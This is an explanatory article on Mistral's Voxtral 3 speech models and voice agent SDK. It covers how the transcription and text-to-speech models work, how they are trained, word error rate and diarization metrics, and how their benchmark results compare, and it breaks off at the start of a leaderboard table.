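# Voxtral 3: Mistral's speech models and voice agent SDK

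## What Mistral released and how voice agents are built

Voxtral 3 is a family of speech models that the French company Mistral AI released on 20 October 2026. Three of the models transcribe speech into text, and one does text-to-speech (TTS), which means generating spoken audio from text. Mistral released them with a software kit for building voice agents, which are programs that hold a spoken conversation and can use other software during it. For example, a voice agent could answer a clinic's phone, look up a caller's file and book an appointment. KIberblick's *Voxtral 3* (2026), a report published on a German trade site the day after the release, lists the same parts. Each part can be used on its own, so a newspaper that wants its interviews transcribed needs only one transcription model.

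In its launch announcement, *Voxtral 3*, Mistral says a voice agent has to listen, reason, speak and take action well at the same time. The speech models only listen and speak. To reason and take action, an agent also needs a general language model, the kind that writes text in chatbots, and the SDK connects it to the speech models before and after it.

Developers use all of this through an API (application programming interface), a set of requests that one program can send to another. A developer's program sends Mistral's servers a recording, the name of a model and a secret key that identifies the account, and gets a transcript back. An SDK (software development kit) is ready-made code that saves the developer from writing such requests by hand. The first example in *Voice*, the entry page of Mistral's audio documentation, transcribes a sample file in about ten lines of Python. It uses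 Mistral's general SDK, which is older than Voxtral 3 and suits single requests. The new voice agent SDK is a separate package for running a whole conversation.

| Full name | Short name | API name | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | Small Transcribe 3 | `voxtral-small-transcribe-3-0` | Transcribes recordings at higher quality |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | Mini Transcribe 3 | `voxtral-mini-transcribe-3-0` | Transcribes recordings at a lower price |
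| Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime 3 | Realtime 3 | `voxtral-mini-transcribe-realtime-3-0` | Transcribes live audio for captions and voice agents |
| Voxtral TTS 3 | TTS 3 | `voxtral-mini-tts-3-0` | Generates speech from text, with preset or cloned voices |

Mini is smaller than Small. TTS 3 is also called "Voxtral Mini TTS 3", including in the announcement, and "Speech 3". Fernandez (2026), in *Voxtral 3*, an article for a Paris web agency, counts five models because he lists a realtime version of TTS 3 separately. Mistral's documentation has a single TTS 3 that works both offline and in live conversation, which makes four models.

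### Parameters, tokens and embeddings

All four models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights, which training adjusts example by example. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. Mini Transcribe 3 has about 4 billion. Small Transcribe 3 was developed from the language model Mistral Small 4, according to Mistral's technical article *Voxtral Transcribe 3* (1 December 2026). The full name of Mistral Small 4 includes "119B", for 119 billion parameters, which is small only by the standards of general language models.

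Open weights are model parameters that a company publishes for anyone to download and run under the terms of a licence. A company can instead keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an API. The difference matters most when a company retires a model, because users can still run a copy they downloaded but lose access to a model offered only through an API.

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Sound isn't divided into such pieces, so a transcription model starts with an encoder, a network that converts the audio into embeddings, each a long list of numbers describing a short stretch of sound. A decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time. It chooses each token based on the embeddings and the tokens it has already written, so after "book an" it favours "appointment" over a similar sound that makes no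 sense there. This reliance on earlier tokens is also why Mistral can train a finished language model to take in audio instead of building a decoder from scratch.

*Voxtral Realtime* (2026), Mistral's paper on an earlier live transcription model, reports that each embedding reaching the decoder represents 80 milliseconds of audio, or 12.5 embeddings per second. A caller who takes two seconds to say "Tuesday at a quarter to six" produces 25 embeddings. The same rate limits the length of a recording, because a decoder has a context window, a maximum number of tokens and embeddings it can take into account at once. *Voxtral* (2025), the paper on the first generation, gives a window of about 32,000 and a maximum recording length of 40 minutes. At 12.5 embeddings per second, 40 minutes of audio takes up 30,000, which leaves a little room for text.

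Text-to-speech does the reverse, turning text tokens into sound. The model can also do this with tokens that represent slices of audio. Mistral's first text-to-speech model, from March 2026, had a vocabulary of 8,192 audio tokens and also produced 12.5 a second.

### Word error rate

The standard measure of a transcript is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines the transcript up with what the speaker really said and counts the wrong words (substitutions, S), the missing words (deletions, D) and the added words (insertions, I). It then divides the total by N, the number of words in the original:

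WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a caller says "book the slot on Tuesday" and the transcript reads "book a slot Tuesday". The transcript has one substitution ("a" for "the") and one deletion ("on"), so there are two errors in five spoken words, a WER of 40%. If the model had also added "please" at the end, that insertion would raise the WER to 60%. Because the number of insertions has no upper limit, the WER of a very bad transcript can exceed 100%.

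The measure weights all words equally, which is a weakness for a voice agent. The 40% transcript above would still get the caller the right appointment. A transcript whose only error is "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday" gets a better score, 20%, but the caller would go to the clinic on the wrong day.

Some languages also need a different unit. Chinese, Japanese and Thai are written without spaces between words, so a word count depends on where the scorer splits the text. In its multilingual results, Mistral counts characters for those three languages and Korean, and words for the rest. It then takes a macro-average, which gives each language's rate equal weight. Icelandic therefore counts as much as English, even if few of a company's callers speak it.

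### Two ways to build a voice agent

Mistral's announcement opens with a scripted phone call in which Béatrice, who has a referral letter in French, wants an appointment. The agent asks for the reference number; she starts with "4402", corrects herself, and gives 4420 1187. The agent then makes a tool call, a structured request that a language model uses to make other software do something. The call, `get_referral(ref="4420 1187")`, returns the text of the letter. The agent explains in English that her doctor is sending her to a dermatologist and offers Tuesday at 5:45 pm. When she agrees, a second tool call books the slot. The script gives a fair picture of the job, in which the agent must discard a false start, handle two languages, and take two actions that depend on getting eight digits right. Because it was written for a launch, it is not evidence of how often the agent would succeed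 with a real caller.

Mistral's design for such a call is a pipeline, a chain of separate models for listening, reasoning and speaking. Realtime 3 transcribes the caller's words as they arrive and detects when the caller's turn ends. A language model, Mistral Small 4 in the basic offer, takes that text and produces either a reply or a tool call. Fernandez explains that when a company writes its own tool, the company's application carries out the call. The result goes back to the language model as more text. TTS 3 speaks the reply. *Voxtral 3* (2026), an assessment by Le Recul, a French site that checks AI companies' claims, compares the three models to an ear, a brain and a voice.

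The alternative is a speech-to-speech model, a single model that takes in audio and produces audio without separate transcription and text-to-speech models. Some companies sell both. Le Recul notes in a price comparison that ElevenLabs, best known for synthetic voices, has both a pipeline for voice agents and speech-to-speech models.

Much of the case for a pipeline is that developers can change its parts separately. In a code sample from Mistral, one setting names the language model (`mistral-small-latest`), another names the voice (`fr_marie_neutral`), and a third holds written instructions for the agent. A developer who wants a stronger model for reasoning changes only the first. Fernandez adds that a company can restrict which tools the agent can use in each situation, so that permission to read a calendar doesn't include permission to change a customer's record. The parts also pass text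 to one another, so when an agent books the wrong day, the developer can check the transcript to see whether the transcription model wrote "Thursday" or the language model misread a correct "Tuesday".

The same connections between models also lose information. A flat "fine" and a cheerful "fine" produce the same transcript, so a language model that receives only the transcript can't tell them apart. Errors also carry forward, so if Realtime 3 gets one digit of a reference number wrong, every later stage works from the wrong number. Running three models in sequence takes time, so Mistral runs them as a continuous stream in which later stages start before earlier ones have finished. A speech-to-speech model can in principle preserve tone of voice, because the part that works out the reply receives the sound itself. But its parts can't be replaced separately, so a developer who likes the voice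 but not the reasoning has to replace both.

Vendors use these terms loosely. On its business solutions page, Mistral calls this chain of transcription, language model and text-to-speech a "speech-to-speech pipeline". It does take in audio and produce audio, but by the usual distinction it is a pipeline because it uses three models to do so.

### From Voxtral to Voxtral 3

The first Voxtral models fit neither design. They took in speech or text and produced only text, so one model did both the listening and the reasoning. A user could ask a question aloud, or speak a request that triggered a tool call, without the speech first being transcribed. To get enough spoken requests for training, Mistral converted written ones into synthetic speech. *Voxtral* reports that models trained only on synthetic speech did poorly with real voices, especially accented ones. The most common failure was that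 the model transcribed the question instead of answering it. To fix this, Mistral added recordings of real people asking questions.

Mistral's later releases each took on a narrower job.

| Date | Release | What it did | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Voxtral (Small and Mini) | Transcribed, translated and summarised speech, and answered questions about it | 8 or 9 |
| February 2026 | Voxtral Transcribe 2 (Mini Transcribe 2 and Realtime) | Transcribed recordings and live audio | 13 |
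| March 2026 | Voxtral TTS | Generated speech | 9 |
| October 2026 | Voxtral 3 | Transcribes recordings and live audio, generates speech, and adds the voice agent SDK | About 50 for recordings, over 40 live, over 35 for speech |

The number of languages in the first row is uncertain. Speech Technology Magazine's *Mistral Unveils Voxtral Open Source AI Voice Model* lists eight: English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Hindi, German, Dutch and Italian. In December 2026, Mistral retrospectively put the number at nine. Mistral's *Voxtral transcribes at the speed of sound* (2026) lists the thirteen languages of February 2026: those eight plus Chinese, Arabic, Russian, Japanese and Korean. Voxtral TTS spoke the original eight and Arabic, according to Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026). That spring, a company could therefore use Mistral's models to transcribe a caller speaking Japanese, but not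 to answer in Japanese.

On 31 October 2026, soon after the launch, Mistral deprecated Mini Transcribe 2 and Voxtral TTS, meaning it advises against using them for new projects, and named their Voxtral 3 successors as replacements. Mistral's *Models Overview* still lists the July 2025 Voxtral Small as a current audio model, for answering questions about a recording. It is easy to confuse with Small Transcribe 3, which only transcribes.

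Before Voxtral 3, four models were available to download from Mistral's *Voxtral* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They were the two from July 2025, Realtime from February and Voxtral TTS from March. None of the Voxtral 3 models is available to download, which Le Recul points out is a first for the line.

### How many languages

Between February and October, the number of languages supported for transcribing recordings rose from 13 to about 50. For live transcription, TrustList's *Voxtral 3* (2026), an entry in a software directory, repeats Mistral's figure of more than 40 languages. Fernandez gives 45 "languages and dialects", so the number of languages alone is unclear. For generated speech, the announcement gives more than 35 languages and more than 50 dialects.

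Mistral has given conflicting figures for how many languages Voxtral supports in recordings. In October it said 50, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. In its December article it said 53, including 22 official EU languages. A chart in the announcement compares seven transcription models on the 45 languages they all support, which include 21 official EU languages, all except Croatian, Irish and Maltese. If 22 is correct, Voxtral supports just one of those three, so a buyer who needs any of them would do well to test it first.

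A voice agent has to transcribe live speech and then reply aloud, so it can hold a conversation only in a language that Realtime 3, the language model and TTS 3 all support. With Mistral's own voices, that means at most the 35 or so languages that TTS 3 speaks, and possibly fewer, since Realtime 3 and the language model may not support all of them. Mistral promises real-time conversations in more than 50 languages in its launch summary, but that figure is for transcribing recordings.

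## How the models for recorded audio turn speech into text

Small Transcribe 3 and Mini Transcribe 3 work on finished recordings, such as an interview or an hour-long meeting. An adapter between the encoder and the decoder reduces the number of embeddings. Mistral took this architecture from the first Voxtral models of 2025 and trains the three parts together. The 2025 paper *Voxtral* describes the encoder and adapter most fully, though Mistral may have changed some details since.

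### From sound to embeddings

The 2025 models first convert a recording into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers that gives the strength of the sound in 128 frequency bands every hundredth of a second. An encoder then halves the number of time steps and produces 50 embeddings per second of audio. Mistral adapted this encoder from Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's open-weights transcription model.

The encoder works in both directions, so the embedding for each moment depends on the sound before and after it. If a doctor mumbles the first syllable of "dermatologist", the clear syllables that follow help to identify it. Realtime 3 has a one-way encoder because in a live call the later sound hasn't arrived yet.

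In the 2025 models, this two-way view covers only one 30-second chunk at a time. The encoder processes the chunks separately, which saves computation on long files, and then joins the results. When a word falls across a boundary, the decoder has to join the two halves. The software also pads every file to the next multiple of 30 seconds, so a five-second voice note takes up as much room as a 30-second one. Mistral kept the padding because training without it raised the WER in French by half a percentage point, though English results hardly changed.

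The adapter is a small network that merges every four embeddings into one, which leaves 12.5 per second. Mistral chose that rate after comparing 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 embeddings per second. Transcripts were about as good at 25 and 12.5 as at 50, but at 6.25 the French WER rose by more than a percentage point. On a test of spoken questions, the model scored 1.5 points higher at 12.5 than at 50. Mistral hypothesizes that at this rate an audio embedding carries about as much information as the embedding of a text token, the kind of input a language model already handles well.

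### Fitting an hour into the context window

Mini Transcribe 3 accepts recordings of up to 60 minutes, according to Mistral. At 12.5 embeddings per second, an hour of audio produces 45,000 embeddings, compared with 180,000 without the adapter. Mistral documents a context window of 65,536 tokens for Mini, so an hour of audio leaves 20,536 tokens for the transcript and any vocabulary the developer supplies.

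In Mistral's *Offline Transcription*, a guide that covers the previous generation's Mini Transcribe 2, a 203-second speech by Barack Obama becomes 635 tokens of text. At that pace, an hour would need about 11,300 tokens, which fits in the window with roughly 9,000 to spare. With timestamps, the same speech takes 1,316 tokens, or about 23,300 an hour, which is some 2,800 more than the window has room for. Mini Transcribe 3 may write timestamps more compactly, so an hour might still fit, but anyone who needs timestamps for a full hour should check that the transcript reaches the end.

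The usage figures in that example also show that Mini Transcribe 2 still pads audio to a multiple of 30 seconds. Subtracting the transcript and four prompt tokens from the total leaves 2,625 tokens for the audio. At 12.5 tokens per second, that is exactly 210 seconds, the first multiple of 30 above the recording's 203 seconds.

Mini Transcribe 2 accepted much longer files, up to three hours per request, according to Mistral's *Speech Transcription*. A three-hour file would produce 135,000 embeddings, more than twice what Mini Transcribe 3 can hold at once. Mistral doesn't explain the difference. A court that used to send a three-hour hearing as one file will probably need to split it for Mini Transcribe 3.

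### What the decoders start from

Mini's decoder starts from Ministral 3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, and Small's starts from the much larger Mistral Small 4. Mistral copies each language model's weights into the decoder and continues training with audio. The 2025 Voxtral Mini also started from a model called Ministral 3B, but an older one from October 2024.

Most of a Voxtral model's parameters are in its language model. The 2025 Mini had 4.7 billion parameters in total, with 640 million in the encoder and 25 million in the adapter. The 2025 Small had 24.3 billion, but its encoder, which processes the sound, was the same size as Mini's. Nearly all of Small's additional parameters were in the language model.

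That knowledge affects the transcript because sound alone often doesn't determine the spelling. The English town of Towcester, for example, is pronounced "toaster". A decoder will probably write "toaster" if the town's name was rare in its training text, but with enough examples it can use the rest of the sentence to choose "Towcester". Mistral found that starting from a larger language model improved results on the names of medicines, places and well-known people. It publishes no figures for this comparison, but the finding makes sense because a larger model can retain more of the rare names in its training text.

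### The sequence the decoder works through

The decoder receives everything as a single sequence, with the parts always in the same order.

| Order | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start marker | Always present |
| 2 | Audio embeddings | Encoder and adapter |
| 3 | Context marker and context terms | Developer, optional |
| 4 | Repeat token | Always present |
| 5 | Switches for language identification, timestamps and speakers | Developer's settings, optional |
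| 6 | Language of the recording | Developer or decoder, optional |
| 7 | Transcript | Decoder |
| 8 | End marker | Decoder |

The repeat token is an instruction to transcribe the recording. It dates from the 2025 models, which Mistral trained on two kinds of example. Suppose a recording contains "I have a rash" followed by "It started on Monday". In a repetition example, the audio of "I have a rash" comes with the text "I have a rash". In a continuation example, the same audio comes with the text "It started on Monday", which teaches the model to carry on from speech as it would in a conversation. A repeat token or a "next" token indicated whether the model should produce the repetition or the continuation.

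*Voxtral* reports that a model trained only on repetition transcribed well but scored almost zero on spoken questions. A model trained only on continuation answered them well but had a WER of nearly 60%. An equal mix did almost as well as the better model on each task, and Mistral used it for the general Voxtral models. Small Transcribe 3 and Mini Transcribe 3 only have to transcribe, so Mistral trains them on repetition.

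### Switches for language and speakers

The optional switches let one model produce several kinds of transcript. Mistral masks them during training, which usually means that the model is trained to predict only what follows them. If transcripts with speaker labels always come after the speaker switch, the model learns to write labels when that switch is present and plain text when it is absent. When the model is in use, the API fills in the switches from the developer's settings before the decoder writes anything.

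A developer who knows the language of a recording can specify it, for example with `language="en"`, and the API adds it to the sequence as a hint. This is useful for very short recordings, because a single "no" could be English, Spanish or Italian. Without the hint, the decoder identifies the language from the sound, and the language switch makes it output the language before the transcript.

Diarization, the labelling of who said which words, needs the setting `diarize=True`. This turns on the speaker switch, which makes the decoder label each speaker, and the timestamp switch, which makes it write when each speaker starts and stops. Voxtral's decoder writes both the words and the speaker labels, while many transcription services use a separate program for the labels and match its output to the words afterwards. The wording can therefore help to identify the speaker. For example, "What brings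 you in today?" is more likely to come from a doctor than from a patient. If the encoder still works in 30-second chunks, the decoder is the only part that can link a voice in minute 40 to the same voice in minute 2.

The labels are anonymous. According to Mistral's audio documentation, a developer can attach names by supplying reference clips of known speakers. These clips could help with the three-hour hearing, where the judge might otherwise get a different label in each piece.

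### Context biasing with a drug name

Context biasing means giving the model terms or text in advance so that it recognises them. The sample letter in Mistral's launch announcement mentions a hydrocortisone cream, which treats inflamed skin. Suppose the dermatologist later dictates "continue the hydrocortisone" and mumbles the end of the word. The sound could then pass for "hydrocodone", an opioid painkiller. The clinic can add this setting to its request:

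`context_bias=["hydrocortisone", "Follow-up visit for eczema"]`

These words go into the sequence after the audio and before the transcript. Suppose the decoder has written "continue the hydroco" and must choose what comes next. The numbers here are invented, but it might give "done" a probability of 55% and "rtisone" 40% without the list, and 20% and 75% with the list in its context. The list changes how the decoder interprets an unclear sound, but it never reaches the encoder, so the audio embeddings are identical in both cases.

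The second item in the setting is an ordinary phrase. It can help even though it names no drug, because a skin cream is a more likely treatment for eczema than an opioid. Both models accept free text like this as well as key terms. The clinic can send a different list with every recording, perhaps taken from the patient's file, without having to fine-tune the model (train it further) on the clinic's data.

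Biasing can also cause mistakes. If the patient takes hydrocodone, a list that contains only hydrocortisone makes the wrong drug more likely to appear in the notes, so a careful clinic would list both. A term may also have no effect if its spelling gives little clue to its sound. For example, listing "Towcester" may not help a decoder that has never learned that the name is pronounced "toaster".

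Mistral limited the bias list for Mini Transcribe 2 to 100 words or phrases and described biasing in languages other than English as experimental. For Mini Transcribe 3, it says the list shares the 65,536-token window with the audio. A ten-minute dictation uses 7,500 embeddings, which leaves room for a very long list. After an hour of speech at Obama's pace, about 9,000 tokens would remain.

### Four phases of training

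Mistral trains the models for recorded audio in four phases. In pre-training, the longest phase, the model learns to predict the transcripts of a large variety of recordings token by token. For the 2025 models, Mistral cut recordings into short segments with matching text and used another speech recognition model to transcribe recordings that had no transcript. This makes far more audio usable, but the new model may learn some of the other model's errors.

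The long-context phase doubles the window with a published method called YaRN. If 65,536 tokens is the doubled size, the model started with a window of 32,768, about the same as the first Voxtral's and too small for an hour of audio. A decoder keeps track of order by rotating pairs of numbers in each token's representation by an angle that grows with the token's position. Some pairs rotate fast enough to distinguish neighbouring tokens. Others rotate so slowly that they don't complete a turn within the original window, so positions beyond it produce angles that never occurred in training. YaRN slows the slow pairs further, so that after a doubling, position 60,000 gets roughly the angle that position 30,000 had before. It leaves the fast pairs unchanged so that the model can still distinguish neighbouring tokens.

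Mistral then lowers the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, over a short final stretch called the cooldown. Large steps make quick progress early on but later keep overshooting the best values. Mistral uses high-quality examples for the cooldown, which is sensible because no later examples will dilute their effect.

The last phase is offline direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Mistral uses to fix specific faults in the model's output. DPO trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same input, one better and one worse. For a transcription model, the better one could be a correct transcript and the worse one a version that repeats a sentence over and over. Training reduces this quantity, the loss:

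loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(better) / p₀(better) ) − log( p(worse) / p₀(worse) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a transcript, and p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this phase began. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. At the start p equals p₀, so both inner logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the better transcript's probability from 20% to 30% and lowers the worse one's from 30% to 20%, the loss falls to 0.37 with β at 1. Measuring against the frozen copy helps keep the model close to what it already did well.

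"Offline" means that the pairs exist before this phase starts. In online DPO, the model produces new pairs as it trains and a separate scoring model ranks them. In 2025, Mistral compared the two methods on answers to questions about recordings. For Voxtral Small, an automated judge rated 86.6% of answers helpful before DPO, 87.3% after offline DPO and 88.3% after online DPO. These gaps are small compared with the variation between repeated judgements. The WER on short English recordings went from 6.31% to 6.32% with offline DPO and to 6.50% with online DPO. Mistral doesn't say which faults it set out to fix in Voxtral 3 or why it chose the offline method, though these results would support that choice for a model that only transcribes.

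### What Small Transcribe 3 cannot do yet

Mistral released both models for recorded audio as public previews. KIberblick noted at the time that Small Transcribe 3 could only transcribe, and that Mistral had announced it would also translate, answer questions about a recording, and write summaries. In early December 2026, Mistral was still directing developers to a chat model for questions and summaries, and its overview of the audio tools didn't list either as an ability of Small Transcribe 3.

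Adding them will probably take further training, because in the 2025 experiments a model trained only on repetition could barely answer spoken questions. The architecture can support them, since the 2025 Voxtral Small did all three jobs with the same kind of encoder, adapter and decoder. For now, a developer can give the finished transcript to a language model to translate or summarise.

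## How accurate the transcripts of recordings are

Mistral's main test of Small Transcribe 3 and Mini Transcribe 3 uses FLEURS, a public collection of recordings in which people read the same sentences aloud in 102 languages. Mistral says FLEURS has about three hours of speech for each language that Voxtral supports. For the launch, Mistral compared its two models with five others on the 45 languages that all seven support, or roughly 135 hours of audio.

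### Read sentences in 45 languages

Mistral ran every model in two settings. In the forced setting, the request specifies the language. In the inferred setting, the model has to identify it.

| Model | Company | Average WER, higher figure | Average WER, lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Transcribe 3 | Mistral | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft AI Transcribe 2 | Microsoft | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Mini Transcribe 3 | Mistral | 4.6% | 4.5% |
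| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Google | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Scribe v2 | ElevenLabs | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT Transcribe | OpenAI | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | OpenAI | 16.0% | 14.9% |

The lower figure is probably from the forced setting, where the request specifies the language, because a correct hint about the language removes one source of mistakes. The order of the chart's legend suggests the opposite, since the legend lists the forced setting first and the higher figure comes first for each model. But that would mean six of the seven models did worse when given the language, which is hard to believe.

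Gemini 3.5 Transcribe has the widest gap, at 1.6 points. A model that mistakes a Danish sentence for Norwegian can get nearly every word wrong, so about 16 such errors per thousand sentences would explain the whole difference. The gap matters only when the language isn't known in advance, as on a hotline that takes calls in several languages.

In the launch text, Mistral says that Small outperforms Whisper, Scribe v2 and Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. It doesn't mention Microsoft AI Transcribe 2, which has the same two figures as Small in the accompanying chart. Mistral's December article acknowledges that Small "matches" Microsoft's model, and adds GPT Transcribe to the models that Small beats. It also puts Mini in third place, although Mini and Gemini 3.5 Transcribe tie at 4.5% in one of the two settings. Le Recul complained in October that several of Mistral's first places don't hold up if you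 read its charts to the end, and the tie with Microsoft is an example.

Mistral calls Mini's result strong for a model in the same size class as Whisper. The two are only loosely similar in size, since Mini has about 4 billion parameters and Whisper large-v3, which dates from 2023, has about 1.5 billion. It is more impressive that Mini comes within half a percentage point of Small, or one extra error in every 200 words, because Small starts from a far larger language model.

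The figures aren't directly comparable with those for earlier Voxtral models. Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 2* gives a WER of about 4% on FLEURS for Mini Transcribe 2, averaged over ten languages. Its successor's 4.5% average includes Gujarati, Icelandic, Kannada and many other languages that the older model didn't support.

An average over 45 languages can also hide a high error rate in one of them. A model with a WER of 3.6% in 44 languages and 22% in the other averages 4.0%, the same as a model with 4.0% in all 45. So a hospital in Reykjavik needs the figure for Icelandic. Mistral counted 53 supported languages in December, so this average leaves out eight of them.

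Read sentences are also easier to transcribe than most conversation, because people reading aloud rarely restart or correct themselves and nobody interrupts them. Reading also hides dialect. An Arabic speaker will normally read a text in Modern Standard Arabic but may phone a clinic in Moroccan Arabic, which has different words for many everyday things. Traditional phone lines also cut off sound above about 3,400 hertz, which removes much of the difference between "s" and "f". A clinic can therefore expect a higher WER on its own calls than the 4% in the chart, but it can't work out from the chart how much higher.

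### How text normalisation changes the score

Before counting errors, a scorer has to decide which differences between two texts are errors. Suppose the reference transcript, the correct version prepared by a person, reads "I'm seeing Dr. Martin at 5:45." and the model writes "i am seeing doctor martin at five forty-five". A word-by-word comparison finds four substitutions and two insertions against six reference words, which gives a WER of 100% even though the model transcribed every word correctly. Text normalisation avoids this by converting both texts to the same style before the comparison.

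Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests AI models, describes detailed rules for normalising English transcripts in its *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*. It starts with OpenAI's normaliser for Whisper, which puts everything in lower case, deletes "um" and "uh", expands contractions and standardises numbers and spelling. The firm adds its own rules so that "CLM-2024-0873" matches "CLM 2024 0873" and "mg/dL" matches "milligrams per deciliter". It keeps symbols that carry meaning, so a model that turns "$50" into "50" still gets an error.

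These rules don't transfer to other languages. German speakers say 25 as one word, "fünfundzwanzig", literally "five and twenty". If the normaliser only handles English numbers, a model that writes "fünfundzwanzig" where the reference has "25" is marked wrong for a number it recognised correctly, which raises the German WER. Gladia, a company that sells transcription, makes a similar point about turning spoken forms into written ones. Each language has its own grammar and inflections, which a single set of rules can't cover.

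Rules can also hide real errors. Deleting accents does little harm in English, where "café" and "cafe" are the same word, but in French it erases the difference between "ou" ("or") and "où" ("where"). In Hindi, most vowels are marks attached to a consonant. A rule that deletes these marks reduces "की", "को" and "के", three different grammatical words, to the same letter. A model could then confuse them constantly without affecting its score.

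A multilingual average therefore depends partly on the normaliser, and a ranking may too. If the reference has digits, a model that usually writes digits has an advantage over one that writes numbers out, and the size of that advantage depends on how well the normaliser's rules handle numbers in each language. This alone could account for a half-point difference between two models.

Mistral wrote its own multilingual normaliser and published the code in December, about six weeks after the chart. Because FLEURS is also public, competitors no longer have to take the chart on trust. They can repeat the test under Mistral's rules, or change a rule and see whether the ranking changes. Publishing the code doesn't make the rules neutral, since a company that develops a normaliser while testing its own model will first notice where that model's output is unfairly marked wrong.

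Much of the research on comparable scoring has been in English. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) compares more than 60 transcription systems on 11 datasets with standardised text normalisation, and it criticises the field for relying heavily on short English clips. Mistral ran its 45-language comparison itself, but the comparison includes languages that most tests leave out.

### Putting words under the right speaker

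Correct words in a meeting transcript can still mislead if they appear under the wrong name. Mistral measures this with concatenated minimum permutation word error rate (cpWER). The scorer joins everything each person said into one text, then does the same for the words under each speaker label in the transcript. Because the labels are anonymous, it tries every way of pairing them with people and keeps the pairing with the fewest errors. It then divides the number of errors by the total number of words spoken.

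Suppose a doctor asks "Does it itch at night" and the patient answers "No only in the morning". The transcript has all ten words right but puts "No" at the end of the doctor's question:

- Speaker 1: "Does it itch at night no"
- Speaker 2: "only in the morning"

When the scorer matches speaker 1 to the doctor, the doctor's text has one extra word and the patient's is missing one. Those two errors in ten words give a cpWER of 20%, while the ordinary WER is zero. The scorer discards the opposite pairing because it would give a cpWER of 110%.

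Mistral reports these results, averaged over five public datasets:

| System | cpWER |
|---|---|
| Small Transcribe 3 | 18.4% |
| Mini Transcribe 3 | 18.6% |
| Pyannote Orchestrator (Precision 3) | 19.0% |
| Microsoft AI Transcribe 2 | 20.3% |
| Scribe v2 | 23.0% |
| Mini Transcribe 2 | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 38.4% |

Mini Transcribe 3 makes about 40% fewer errors than Mini Transcribe 2, which is the clearest improvement in Mistral's results for recordings. All the error rates are much higher than on FLEURS, partly because the recordings are harder and partly because a word placed under the wrong speaker normally counts as two errors. Small's error rate is 18.4%, but that includes misheard, missing and added words, so fewer than about nine words in a hundred must be under the wrong speaker.

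Two of the five datasets, AMI-IHM and AMI-SDM, contain the same English meetings, recorded first through each person's headset and then through a single distant microphone. Switchboard and CallHome contain American phone calls from the 1990s, and AISHELL-4 contains meetings in Mandarin. Unlike FLEURS, this test includes telephone audio and people talking over one another. But the average doesn't show which of these caused the errors, or measure the accuracy of speaker labels in French or Hindi. Mistral also used 30-minute versions of the AMI and AISHELL meetings so that more competitors could process them. For a company with hour-long board meetings, it would be worth testing a few in full, since the speakers have more time to get mixed up.

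The lead over Pyannote, a company that specialises in diarization, is narrow. Each dataset makes up a fifth of the average, so a three-point advantage on one of them is enough to produce the 0.6-point gap between Small and Pyannote. The reference transcripts are also imperfect. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped the distant-microphone version of AMI from its own transcription test because of problems with the transcripts. Faulty references raise every system's error rate, but not necessarily by the same amount, so the order of the first three is less certain than it appears in the table.

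### The dispute over timing-based scores

Researchers have traditionally scored diarization with the diarization error rate (DER), which measures time:

DER = (missed speech + false speech + speech given to the wrong speaker) / total speech

All four quantities are in seconds. False speech is time when the system reports speech but nobody is talking. The score doesn't depend on the words, so the test also works for a program that only detects who is speaking.

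Mistral argues that timing-based measures have shortcomings and that scores should come from the transcript. According to Artificial Analysis, the DER of a commercial transcription service mostly measures how the service times its words, because these services usually supply a time for each word and a scorer has to build the speakers' turns from those times.

Suppose a doctor and a patient take turns of two seconds each with no pauses, and a service reports every turn 0.2 seconds late. The wrong person appears to be speaking for those 0.2 seconds, so the diarization error rate (DER) is about 10%, even though a reader would find every word under the right name. Scorers can ignore a quarter of a second on either side of each change of speaker, which removes this error. But that also excludes most of a quick "yes" or "no" from the score, and those answers are often important in a medical interview.

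The argument is convincing for meeting minutes and call records, where people read the words and seldom check the times. It is weaker for a video editor who wants to cut to whoever is talking. cpWER is also flawed because it combines transcription errors and speaker errors in one score. A system that labels speakers perfectly but mishears one word in five gets 20%, the same as the system in the example above, which heard every word but assigned one to the wrong speaker. A company with a strong transcription model therefore benefits from choosing cpWER, whatever its reasons.

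Artificial Analysis uses a third measure, the word diarization error rate (WDER). For each word in the reference, the scorer checks whom the system reports as speaking at that moment. The WDER is the share of words assigned to the wrong speaker or to nobody. In the example with the doctor, one word out of ten is wrong, so the WDER is 10%, half the cpWER. Misheard words don't affect the WDER, so it is better for judging the speaker labels alone. It still depends somewhat on timing, but a small delay affects only the words next to a change of speaker.

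The firm applies it to 97 English conversations with two to eight speakers, mostly from private recordings. It weights small, medium and large groups equally to prevent a service from getting a good average on two-person calls while failing in meetings.

### An independent test in English

Artificial Analysis also ranks services by ordinary WER on about eight hours of English speech. Half of the score comes from AA-AgentTalk, a set of 469 short clips of speech typical of what voice agents hear. In one, a caller spelling out an account code makes a mistake and corrects it. A quarter comes from speeches in the European Parliament, and the last quarter from recordings of six earnings calls, which contain technical language and overlapping speakers.

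Artificial Analysis keeps AA-AgentTalk private, so developers can't train on it. FLEURS and the five diarization datasets are public, so a model may have been trained on some of their transcripts, even if nobody intended it. Artificial Analysis also corrected the reference transcripts for the speeches and the investor calls. One parliamentary transcript had "third counties" where the speaker said "third countries", so a correct transcription would have been counted as an error.

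Small Transcribe 3 came third in this ranking at launch. By 24 November, it was in joint fifth place on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. The last column below shows how long a one-hour recording would take to transcribe at the speeds the firm measured.

| Model | Company | WER | Time for one hour of audio |
|---|---|---|---|
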